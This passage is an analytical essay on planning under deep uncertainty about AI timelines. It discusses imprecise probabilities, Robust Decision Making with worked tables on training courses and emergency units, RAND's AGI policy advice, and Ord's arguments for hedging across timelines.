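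The background event adds −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both options and happens whichever one a person chooses. Yet including it changes the preferred option from A to B. Vinding replies that the background changes what we can expect overall, so the reversal may be reasonable, and that maximality has worse faults. But the background leaves the difference between A and B unchanged under every distribution, so it is hard to see why learning about it should change the choice. Clifton suggests taking the midpoint of the differences between the options, which solves this problem but can lead to circular preferences.

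DiGiovanni raises a different worry in a comment on the essay. When we know very little, we may not even be able to say whether the good end of an option's range is further from zero than the bad end, and then the degree of preference has no clear sign. In the funder's case, for example, with a lower end of 20%, the midpoint rule favours fast work over slow work only if the upper end is above 55%. If the funder can say only that the upper end is between 50% and 70%, they can't tell which option the rule favours.

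Vinding accepts that some comparisons will remain unsettled but expects far fewer than under maximality. That seems right for choices like the funder's, where the range has rough limits, but less clear for the distant future, where nobody can say even roughly what the limits are. Mogensen asks the more basic question of what a degree of preference means, since maximality gives a yes-or-no answer about whether to prefer one option to another.

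### Trimming the edge

A milder proposal in the competition is to keep maximality but ignore distributions in a thin margin at the edge of the credal set. DiGiovanni already accepts that the edge is vague. If there is no fact about whether a distribution belongs in the set, it seems odd that whether we have any guidance should depend on that distribution alone.

For the funder, trimming changes nothing unless it is drastic. Cutting the range from 20–70% to 25–65% still leaves values of p on both sides of 37.5%. Fast work would become the only permitted choice only if the trim removed everything below 37.5%, which is 35% of the range. If the range had been 36% to 70%, a small trim would have been enough. So trimming helps when only values near the edge of the range favor a different option, and its supporters agree that it would leave many comparisons about the far future unsettled. A reader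 asked for an example of an action that the trimmed rule would recommend.

Trimming may also be less of a change than it appears. A funder who doesn't find probabilities below 25% credible enough to affect the decision can leave them out of the range from the start, and ordinary maximality will then give the same answer as trimming. The proposal is best understood as advice to include in the range only the probabilities one would let block a decision.

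A reader of Vinding's essay objected to the idea of an outlier, arguing that if each distribution is just one admissible way of representing what we know, no distribution in the set is more central or trustworthy than another. Vinding answers that a vague edge suggests plausibility declines gradually instead of dropping suddenly. Each view could be right for different forecasters, but those who do recognise a gradual decline have reason to use it, as Hill does with nested sets.

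### Choosing in order to learn

The rules so far take the range as given, but some choices would narrow it. Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, designed simulations of such choices for another competition entry, *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026). The simulated agents could try any of ten projects, about half of them harmful, or choose a safe option worth nothing. Trying a project gave them noisy evidence about its value. There were 300 runs of 500 steps each.

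An agent with a precise starting belief earned about 661 on average. An agent that had a range and picked at random among the options maximality permitted earned about 670, which is not a meaningful difference. A third agent had the same range but took the safe option unless some project was better even in the worst case. It never tried a project, so it learned nothing and earned zero.

The third agent's trouble came from treating "unsettled" as a reason to do nothing. Maximality does not require inaction, and DiGiovanni replied that the argument for cluelessness never recommended it. The result is still useful for a funder, because committees often reject unsettled cases. A second simulation supports DiGiovanni. When agents had to choose once, with balanced evidence and no feedback, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin.

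The essay also considers a single decision about whether to explore an unfamiliar field. Staying in a familiar field earns 1 per step. The new field earns 2 per step if it turns out well, but if it turns out badly, the explorer loses 50 once and returns to the familiar field. With 100 steps left, exploring is worthwhile if the chance of a good result is above 34%, and with 500 steps left, the threshold is 9%. An agent who puts that chance between 15% and 90% should explore with 500 steps left, because exploring is better at every probability in the range. With only 100 left, the range does not settle the matter, because 34% falls inside it.

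DiGiovanni's main objections are that exploring may not reveal the considerations that matter most, and that we don't know how many steps are left. The second objection applies directly to the funder, because if an Automated Coder arrived early, the funder would have less time to use what it learned from the first grants.

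## Which plans hold up across many possible timelines?

The funder in the last example had to guess how much time was left. A planner can instead ask how wrong the forecast could be before each plan stopped working. Researchers at the policy institute RAND developed a method for doing this, Robust Decision Making (RDM), for long-range problems such as climate change. RDM uses a computer model to test plans in many cases and find a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, though it may be the best in none.

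### Starting from the plan

A conventional analysis settles on the likeliest future and then picks the best plan for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe RDM as running the analysis backward. Analysts start with a plan and search for the futures in which it fails. They work through four steps, usually more than once:

1. The people who share the decision list their goals, the actions open to them (often called levers), the uncertainties they can't control, and the models that link actions to results.
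2. A computer runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. Statistical software searches the results for the conditions under which the plan misses its goals. This step is called scenario discovery.
4. The participants compare the costs of fixing those weaknesses, then either choose a plan or revise one and start again.

The three-input model of August 2026 is small enough to show this by hand. Suppose a course for safety researchers starts that month, takes 24 months, and succeeds if it finishes before the Automated Coder arrives. The lever is the design of the course. The uncertainties are the present uplift (1.04, 2 or 4), the doubling time (3.5, 5 or 10 months, the last of which is invented) and the target uplift (20 or 32). Together they make 18 cases. The table gives the months until the Automated Coder arrives. The lower figure in each cell is for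 a target of 20, and the higher is for 32.

| Doubling time | Uplift 1.04 | Uplift 2 | Uplift 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 31–34 | 15–17 | 9–12 |
| 5 months | 44–48 | 21–25 | 13–17 |
| 10 months | 89–96 | 42–50 | 27–34 |

The course finishes too late in seven of the 18 cases. In all seven, present uplift is at least 2 and the doubling time is at most 5 months. Eight cases meet both conditions, and the course finishes in time in only one of them, with a month to spare. The conditions' coverage, which is the share of all failures that they capture, is therefore 100%. Their density, which is the share of the cases meeting them that are failures, is 88%. Narrowing the second condition to a doubling time of at most 3.5 months would raise the density to 100% but cut the coverage to 57%.

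With dozens of inputs, nobody could find such conditions by eye. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes the two usual algorithms. The Patient Rule Induction Method starts with a box that holds every case and peels off a thin slice at a time, so that failures make up a growing share of what remains. Classification and regression trees divide the cases into regions that don't overlap. The trees often achieve better coverage and density, but studies have generally found the peeling method more useful for policy work.

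Knowing when the plan fails helps with redesigning it. If trainees could start useful work after 12 months and finish their studies later, the course would be late in only two of the 18 cases, both with an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months. The new version might cost more or teach less, so in the fourth step the funder decides whether the extra safety is worth it.

### A water plan for Southern California

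The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing region east of Los Angeles. In its 2005 plan, the agency aimed to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, but did not account for climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency test the plan in 200 cases, which differed in the future climate, the price of imported water, the spread of water-saving technology and the agency's success in meeting its own targets. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate.

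The plan failed in about 120 cases. Three of the six uncertain inputs caused these failures, and only in combination. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the amount of rain soaking into the region's aquifers had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to affect imports more than expected.

RAND then tested an adaptive version of the plan. It began with the same actions, but every five years the agency would compare projected supply with demand and take further measures if the gap had passed a preset threshold. This change alone reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan that also did more at the start to recycle water and store surpluses for dry years, which failed in 25 cases. Adopting every available improvement at once would have removed nearly all the failures, but it was the hardest option to carry out.

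These results show that the new plan holds up under more assumptions, but they come from a model and don't show how well the plan has worked in practice. Lempert and colleagues also lacked good cost data, so they had to rank the plans by difficulty. But most of the improvement came from the willingness to change course, which required little at the start. Checking the plan every five years suited the agency because its water supply would change over decades. An AI plan would need far more frequent checks, since forecast timelines can move by years within months.

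### Signposts and triggers

An adaptive plan needs signposts, which are the trends that planners watch, and triggers, which are the values at which they change the plan. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues extended this idea to sequences of changes and called the method dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners draw the options as lines like those on a metro map. A line ends where its policy would stop meeting the goals, and the stations are the points where planners could switch to another line. The map shows which first steps leave the most routes open.

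A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. For a quantity that grows like coding uplift in the three-input model, the latest safe trigger is:

trigger uplift = 1 + (target uplift − 1) / 2^(preparation time / doubling time)

Suppose a government needs 12 months to prepare for an Automated Coder and expects one when uplift reaches 20. If uplift doubles every 5 months, the government has to start preparing when uplift reaches 4.6. If it doubles every 3.5 months, the government has to start at 2.8. If it doubles every 2 months, the rate that Anthropic's staff surveys implied, the government has to start at 1.3, which is below Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 for August.

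If the government set the trigger at 1.3 to be safe and the doubling time turned out to be ten months, the trigger would go off five years before the Automated Coder arrived, and the government would spend its money four years too soon. Planners who use a trigger therefore still have to forecast how fast the signpost will move.

Planners also have to be able to see a signpost in time to act on it. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, warns that where everyone has a reason to keep information secret, a signpost may become visible only when it is already time to react. This applies to AI research inside companies, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed.

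### Three strategies in four worlds

A small example with invented numbers shows when an adaptive plan is worth having. A government is considering an emergency unit for dangerous AI, which would cost 20 and take 24 months to set up. It can act now, wait until an Automated Coder exists, or stage its response by spending 5 today on monitoring and plans, then setting up the unit when a warning sign appears.

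The Automated Coder arrives either in 18 months (early) or in 2040 (late). Takeoff from there to dangerous AI takes either 6 months (fast) or 36 months (slow). Progress is rapid in the early worlds, so the warning sign appears only 6 months before the Automated Coder, compared with 36 months in the late worlds. Without the unit, dangerous AI does damage of 100, and a half-built unit prevents half of it. A unit set up now would need upkeep and rebuilding at a further cost of 30 if the Automated Coder came late.

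Each cell gives the total cost, followed in brackets by the regret, which here compares outcomes within one world and uses no probabilities.

| Strategy | Early, slow | Early, fast | Late, slow | Late, fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 20 (0) | 20 (0) | 50 (30) | 50 (25) | 30 |
| Wait | 20 (0) | 95 (75) | 20 (0) | 95 (70) | 75 |
| Stage | 25 (5) | 75 (55) | 25 (5) | 25 (0) | 55 |

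Staging comes within 5 of the best result in three worlds. It falls further short when arrival is early and takeoff is fast, because the warning sign appears only 12 months before the danger and the unit is half built when the government needs it. When arrival is late and takeoff is fast, the slow approach to the Automated Coder gives enough warning.

Whether staging is robust depends on the definition. If a regret of 10 or less is acceptable, staging passes in three worlds and the other strategies in two each. If the aim is to keep the largest regret small, acting now is better. If half of all early arrivals lead to a fast takeoff, staging has a lower expected cost than acting now as long as the chance of early arrival is below 45%. That threshold falls to 36% if four fifths do, so the dispute over takeoff speed affects even the decision about when to begin.

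Analysts using RDM would use the failure to improve the plan. Suppose the government hires staff and passes the necessary laws now, so that the rest takes only 12 months after the warning sign. If upkeep and rebuilding for that first half of the unit cost 15 when arrival is late, the total cost is 25 in both early worlds and 40 in both late ones. The largest regret drops to 20, lower than for any strategy in the table. The plan improves because the slow parts start early and the quick parts wait for the warning, much as the water agency brought forward some projects and made the rest depend on what it observed.

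### What researchers have done for AI

No published study appears to have applied the full method to AI. That would require a model that links policies to results, a large set of runs and a search for the conditions under which each policy fails. The LessWrong proposal to generate tens of thousands of scenarios with existing open-source software mentions no one already doing this for AI governance. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that testing capabilities across many futures "has yet to be applied seriously to AI".

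Robert Lempert, who helped to create RDM, restated the general case for such methods in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025). He argues that relying on predictions in a rapidly changing world can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. He recommends using several models, learning along the way, and working out solutions with the people affected. The paper's abstract is about the growth of human activity since about 1950 and does not mention AI.

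The main obstacle is probably the lack of a model that estimates what a new law or agency would achieve in each possible future. The AI Futures Model can already produce thousands of possible arrival dates and takeoffs, which would be enough to represent the uncertainties, but it forecasts only what AI will be able to do. In water planning, engineers could estimate how much an extra recycling plant would supply. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI emergency unit, which is why the damage and costs in the example above had to be invented.

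Mengesha and colleagues avoid this problem by using human judgement instead of a simulation. They chose four kinds of threat, including loss of control over AI and AI-enabled cyberattacks, and wrote scenarios for every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended. They rated how much various government capabilities would help in each scenario. The pilot covers only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each rated at most twice, and they treat its rankings as tentative.

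Their most interesting result is that most decision rules put the capabilities in nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If the order held up across rules, a government could start work before agreeing on how cautious to be. However, the orders are similar partly because four of the five rules require a capability to be at least moderately effective and differ only in their other conditions. The fifth rule, which counts only capabilities that stop a crisis outright, gives a very different order. Restricting the deployment of AI passes in 32% of scenarios, the highest share, while mobilising institutions passes in 4%.

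Other work argues for robustness without testing it in this way. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls for policies that hold up across several AI futures, and notes that the OECD's scenarios for 2030 range from a plateau to accelerating progress, with no probabilities assigned. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, considers four futures in which AI accidents reduce the benefits of AI by different amounts. He argues that a country good at limiting such damage could overtake one that developed advanced AI first. He assumes large benefits in all four futures, so they can't show how the strategy would do if AI proved less useful than expected.

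### RAND's advice on artificial general intelligence

Sarma and colleagues give the fullest set of recommendations in a 2026 RAND report on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the report, while the researchers directed, checked and revised the work.

According to the report, some policies are worth having whether such AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or comes from a completely different technology. For governments, these are policies that build technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track their progress, and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on certain timelines. Strict near-term safety requirements, for example, depend on AI arriving early, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs depends on having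 time to respond. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to state their assumptions about timing openly and revisit them as evidence comes in.

They also match each area of policy to its own kind of evidence:

| Policy area | What should prompt action |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated capability, even before anyone releases the AI |
| Research, computing infrastructure and training | Nothing, since support should continue whatever the timeline |
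| Jobs and welfare | Observed effects on employment, wages and productivity |

The case for planning security around the shorter plausible timelines is that being caught unprepared would do far more harm than building evaluation capacity too early. Even a wait-and-see approach to jobs requires early work, because a government can take years to expand unemployment insurance or retraining.

They suggest triggers for a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against tripwires that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, such as professional exams, and none of them alone caused a dramatic change in policy. People dispute what a threshold means once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody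 can fully foresee.

This caution is reasonable, but it weakens the plan in the early, fast world, where the plan matters most. The regret table's figures for staging assume that the government starts work as soon as the sign appears. If officials first spend six months debating what the sign means, they have only six months left in that world, and the unit is a quarter built. A sensible compromise would be to make cheap first steps, such as hiring, automatic and leave costly or restrictive ones to judgement.

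Sarma and colleagues write that too little preparation could mean dangerous AI without safeguards and a chaotic rush to regulate, while too much could burden small companies with rules that large ones can easily afford, hold back open-source and defensive uses of AI, and discourage research that nobody would know was missing. Harm from a disaster is easier to see than harm from excessive caution, so people may underrate the harm from caution. They add that pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending. However, they give no figures for either kind of harm, so a reader can't use their report to work out how much preparation would be too much.

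### Hedging and long projects

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to people who want the arrival of advanced AI to go well. He recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments and universities hedge too little, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may hedge too much and neglect projects that take five years or more, such as starting a research field, building an organisation or finishing a doctorate.

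One of Ord's examples is a book, which takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have without that deadline. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than their next best.

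Late arrival would also change which projects are useful. By 2035 other companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and the US will have had at least one new president. Ord concludes that people planning for that world should be less willing to tailor their work to today's companies and officials, or to say things that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens soon.

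One reader replied that most people should focus on short timelines anyway, because the same effort would do more good there. Fewer people are working on these scenarios, the reader argued, the dangers are greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. The reader also expected work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI came early. Another reader thought that work aimed at early arrival might do more than a little harm, since AI companies have used the prospect of early arrival to justify pushing ahead.

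Ord accepted much of this in a podcast interview in July. He agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected (Wiblin 2026). He still rejected the advice that everyone work only on projects that produce results within a year or two, and preferred that different people specialise in different timelines.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its publisher calls rough, tries to measure part of the disagreement. It estimates that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30% to 50% more if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than if it is fully automated by the end of 2027, partly because extra time makes it easier to prevent a few people from seizing power. Working to reduce takeover risk in the 2027 scenario is therefore more valuable only if a person can lower the risk there by at least 1.3 to 1.5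 times as many percentage points as in the 2035 scenario. The note finds this plausible for experienced researchers who can start immediately, but not for funders, who need time to spend large sums well.

By design, it leaves out how likely each timeline is, which the calculation also needs. If 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the required ratio doubles to between 2.6 and 3. If 2027 is twice as likely, the ratio falls to between 0.65 and 0.75, so early work can be less effective and still be the better choice.

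The same trade-off applies to Ord's book. Suppose a quick project is worth k if transformative AI arrives within five years and 0.5 if it arrives later, while a five-year project is worth nothing in the first case and V in the second. If p is the chance of arrival within five years, the longer project is better when

V > 0.5 + k × p / (1 − p)

With invented values for k, the longer project has to be worth at least this much if it is ready in time:

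| Chance of arrival within five years | Equal leverage (k = 1) | Fourfold leverage (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 4.5 | 16.5 |

At Ord's 20%, an excellent book with a V of 3 is the better choice even if early work has four times the leverage. At 50%, which is the reader's figure for the somewhat different milestone of fully automated AI research, the book wins only if leverage is about equal. At 80%, which someone persuaded by the AI Futures Project's November forecasts might accept, the book loses at either level of leverage. The formula multiplies leverage by the odds, so quadrupling the leverage has the same effect as raising the chance from 20% to 50%. Two people who estimate leverage differently can therefore agree about timelines and still disagree about careers, or the reverse.

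A whole community can do both kinds of work, and probably should, because the first people in a neglected area usually achieve the most. Suppose each kind helps only in its own world, and each doubling of spending on it adds a fixed amount of good there. If p is the probability of early arrival and k is the leverage of early work relative to late work, the best share of the money for early work is k × p / (k × p + 1 − p). That share is 20% at Ord's probability with equal leverage, 50% with fourfold leverage, and 80% if the chance of early arrival is also raised to 50%. The weights still determine how much each kind gets, but under this assumption no disagreement about them would justify dropping either kind entirely.

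### Do probabilities come back with the list of cases?

RDM is meant to help people who can't agree on probabilities, but its results depend on which cases someone chooses to include. The 24-month course described at the start failed in seven of 18 cases, or 39%. Without the invented ten-month doubling time, it fails in seven of 12, or 58%. Adding a two-month doubling time to the original list raises the count to 13 of 24, or 54%, and also changes the conditions for failure, because the course then fails even when present uplift is 1.04. Ranking plans by how many cases they survive gives every case equal weight, as if all were equally probable.

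The choice of scenarios can distort real plans. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for national emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Their own method makes the choice more open by fixing the features in advance and covering every combination. It still leans toward severe scenarios, because they pick the more severe one when several fit, and their scenarios suit a world of rapid AI progress better than a slow one.

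Methods that avoid averages still depend on judgements about probability. In the regret table, deleting the early, fast world would cut staging's largest regret from 55 to 5 and make staging the clear winner. Deciding whether that world is plausible enough to include is a probability judgement with only two possible answers.

The method's defenders can reply that RDM brings in probabilities at the end, once people know which ones matter. In 2007, for example, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office expected renewal to cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 inputs and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack costing over $40 billion, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress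 would cover. Renewal saved money at almost any level of compensation except zero. Members of Congress then had to judge only whether zero compensation was realistic, and many people thought it was not.

That is an advantage over arguing about every input at once, but only if the answer falls clearly on one side of the threshold. In the regret table, the choice between acting now and staging depends on whether the chance of early arrival is above or below about 45%, and AI forecasters disagree about that kind of figure.

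### Robust or merely vague?

Almost everyone can support "technical expertise" or "international coordination", partly because doing so commits nobody to anything. A policy can look robust because its supporters haven't been specific enough for anyone to tell whether it would fail. The water agency's plan could be tested because it had a cost, a goal and a definition of failure.

By that standard, the policies RAND lists as suiting every timeline are only candidates. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they describe would not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines. An evaluation centre that takes four years to staff is no more robust to arrival in 2028 than a doctoral programme. A centre that hires 20 people within six months and can test a new model within two weeks might be robust to it. Specifying the policy this way also shows what it would cost,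 so a government can compare it with other uses of the money.

Vague aims can be politically useful because parties who expect different AI timelines can agree on them and settle the details later. But such agreement shows only that no party objects to the aims.

### Searching around a best guess

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory appears to avoid the problem of choosing cases. The planner starts from a best guess and sets a minimum acceptable result, then considers cases further and further from the guess, in every direction, until the plan falls short of that minimum. The plan's robustness is the largest error in the guess that it is certain to survive.

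In the three-input model, the August values require about 4.25 doublings of 5 months each. A 12-month project finishes in time unless the doubling time is below 2.8 months, which is 44% shorter than the estimate. An 18-month project fails if the doubling time is below 4.2 months, only 15% shorter than the estimate. The planner can make this comparison without probabilities or a list of cases, and the result is easy to explain.

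Info-gap theory can favour a plan that fails in more years, because its search outward from the best guess stops at the first failure. In an invented example, the best guess for the Automated Coder is 2032. Plan A works in every year from 2027 to 2050 except 2030 and 2031, when the agency responsible will be reorganising. Plan B works only from 2029 to 2035. Plan B ranks higher under info-gap theory because it still works if the guess is off by three years in either direction, while plan A fails if the Automated Coder arrives just one year early. Yet over the 24 years, plan B fails in 17 and plan A in only two.

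Preferring plan B makes sense if the true date is probably close to 2032, but people use info-gap theory when they feel unable to judge such probabilities. Robustness also depends on the best guess. If the best guess for the doubling time is 3.5 months instead of 5, the 12-month project's robustness falls from 44% to 19%, and the 18-month project fails even if the guess is exactly right.

RDM searches more widely than info-gap theory but needs limits on the range of cases. Info-gap theory needs a starting guess instead. When Jim Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied both to climate policy in 2012, the recommendations were similar but not identical. For AI timelines, a starting guess seems harder to supply than limits, because forecasters using the same model have medians years apart. A planner who has a guess anyway can use info-gap theory as a quick first check, then test the plans that pass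 against dates far from the guess.
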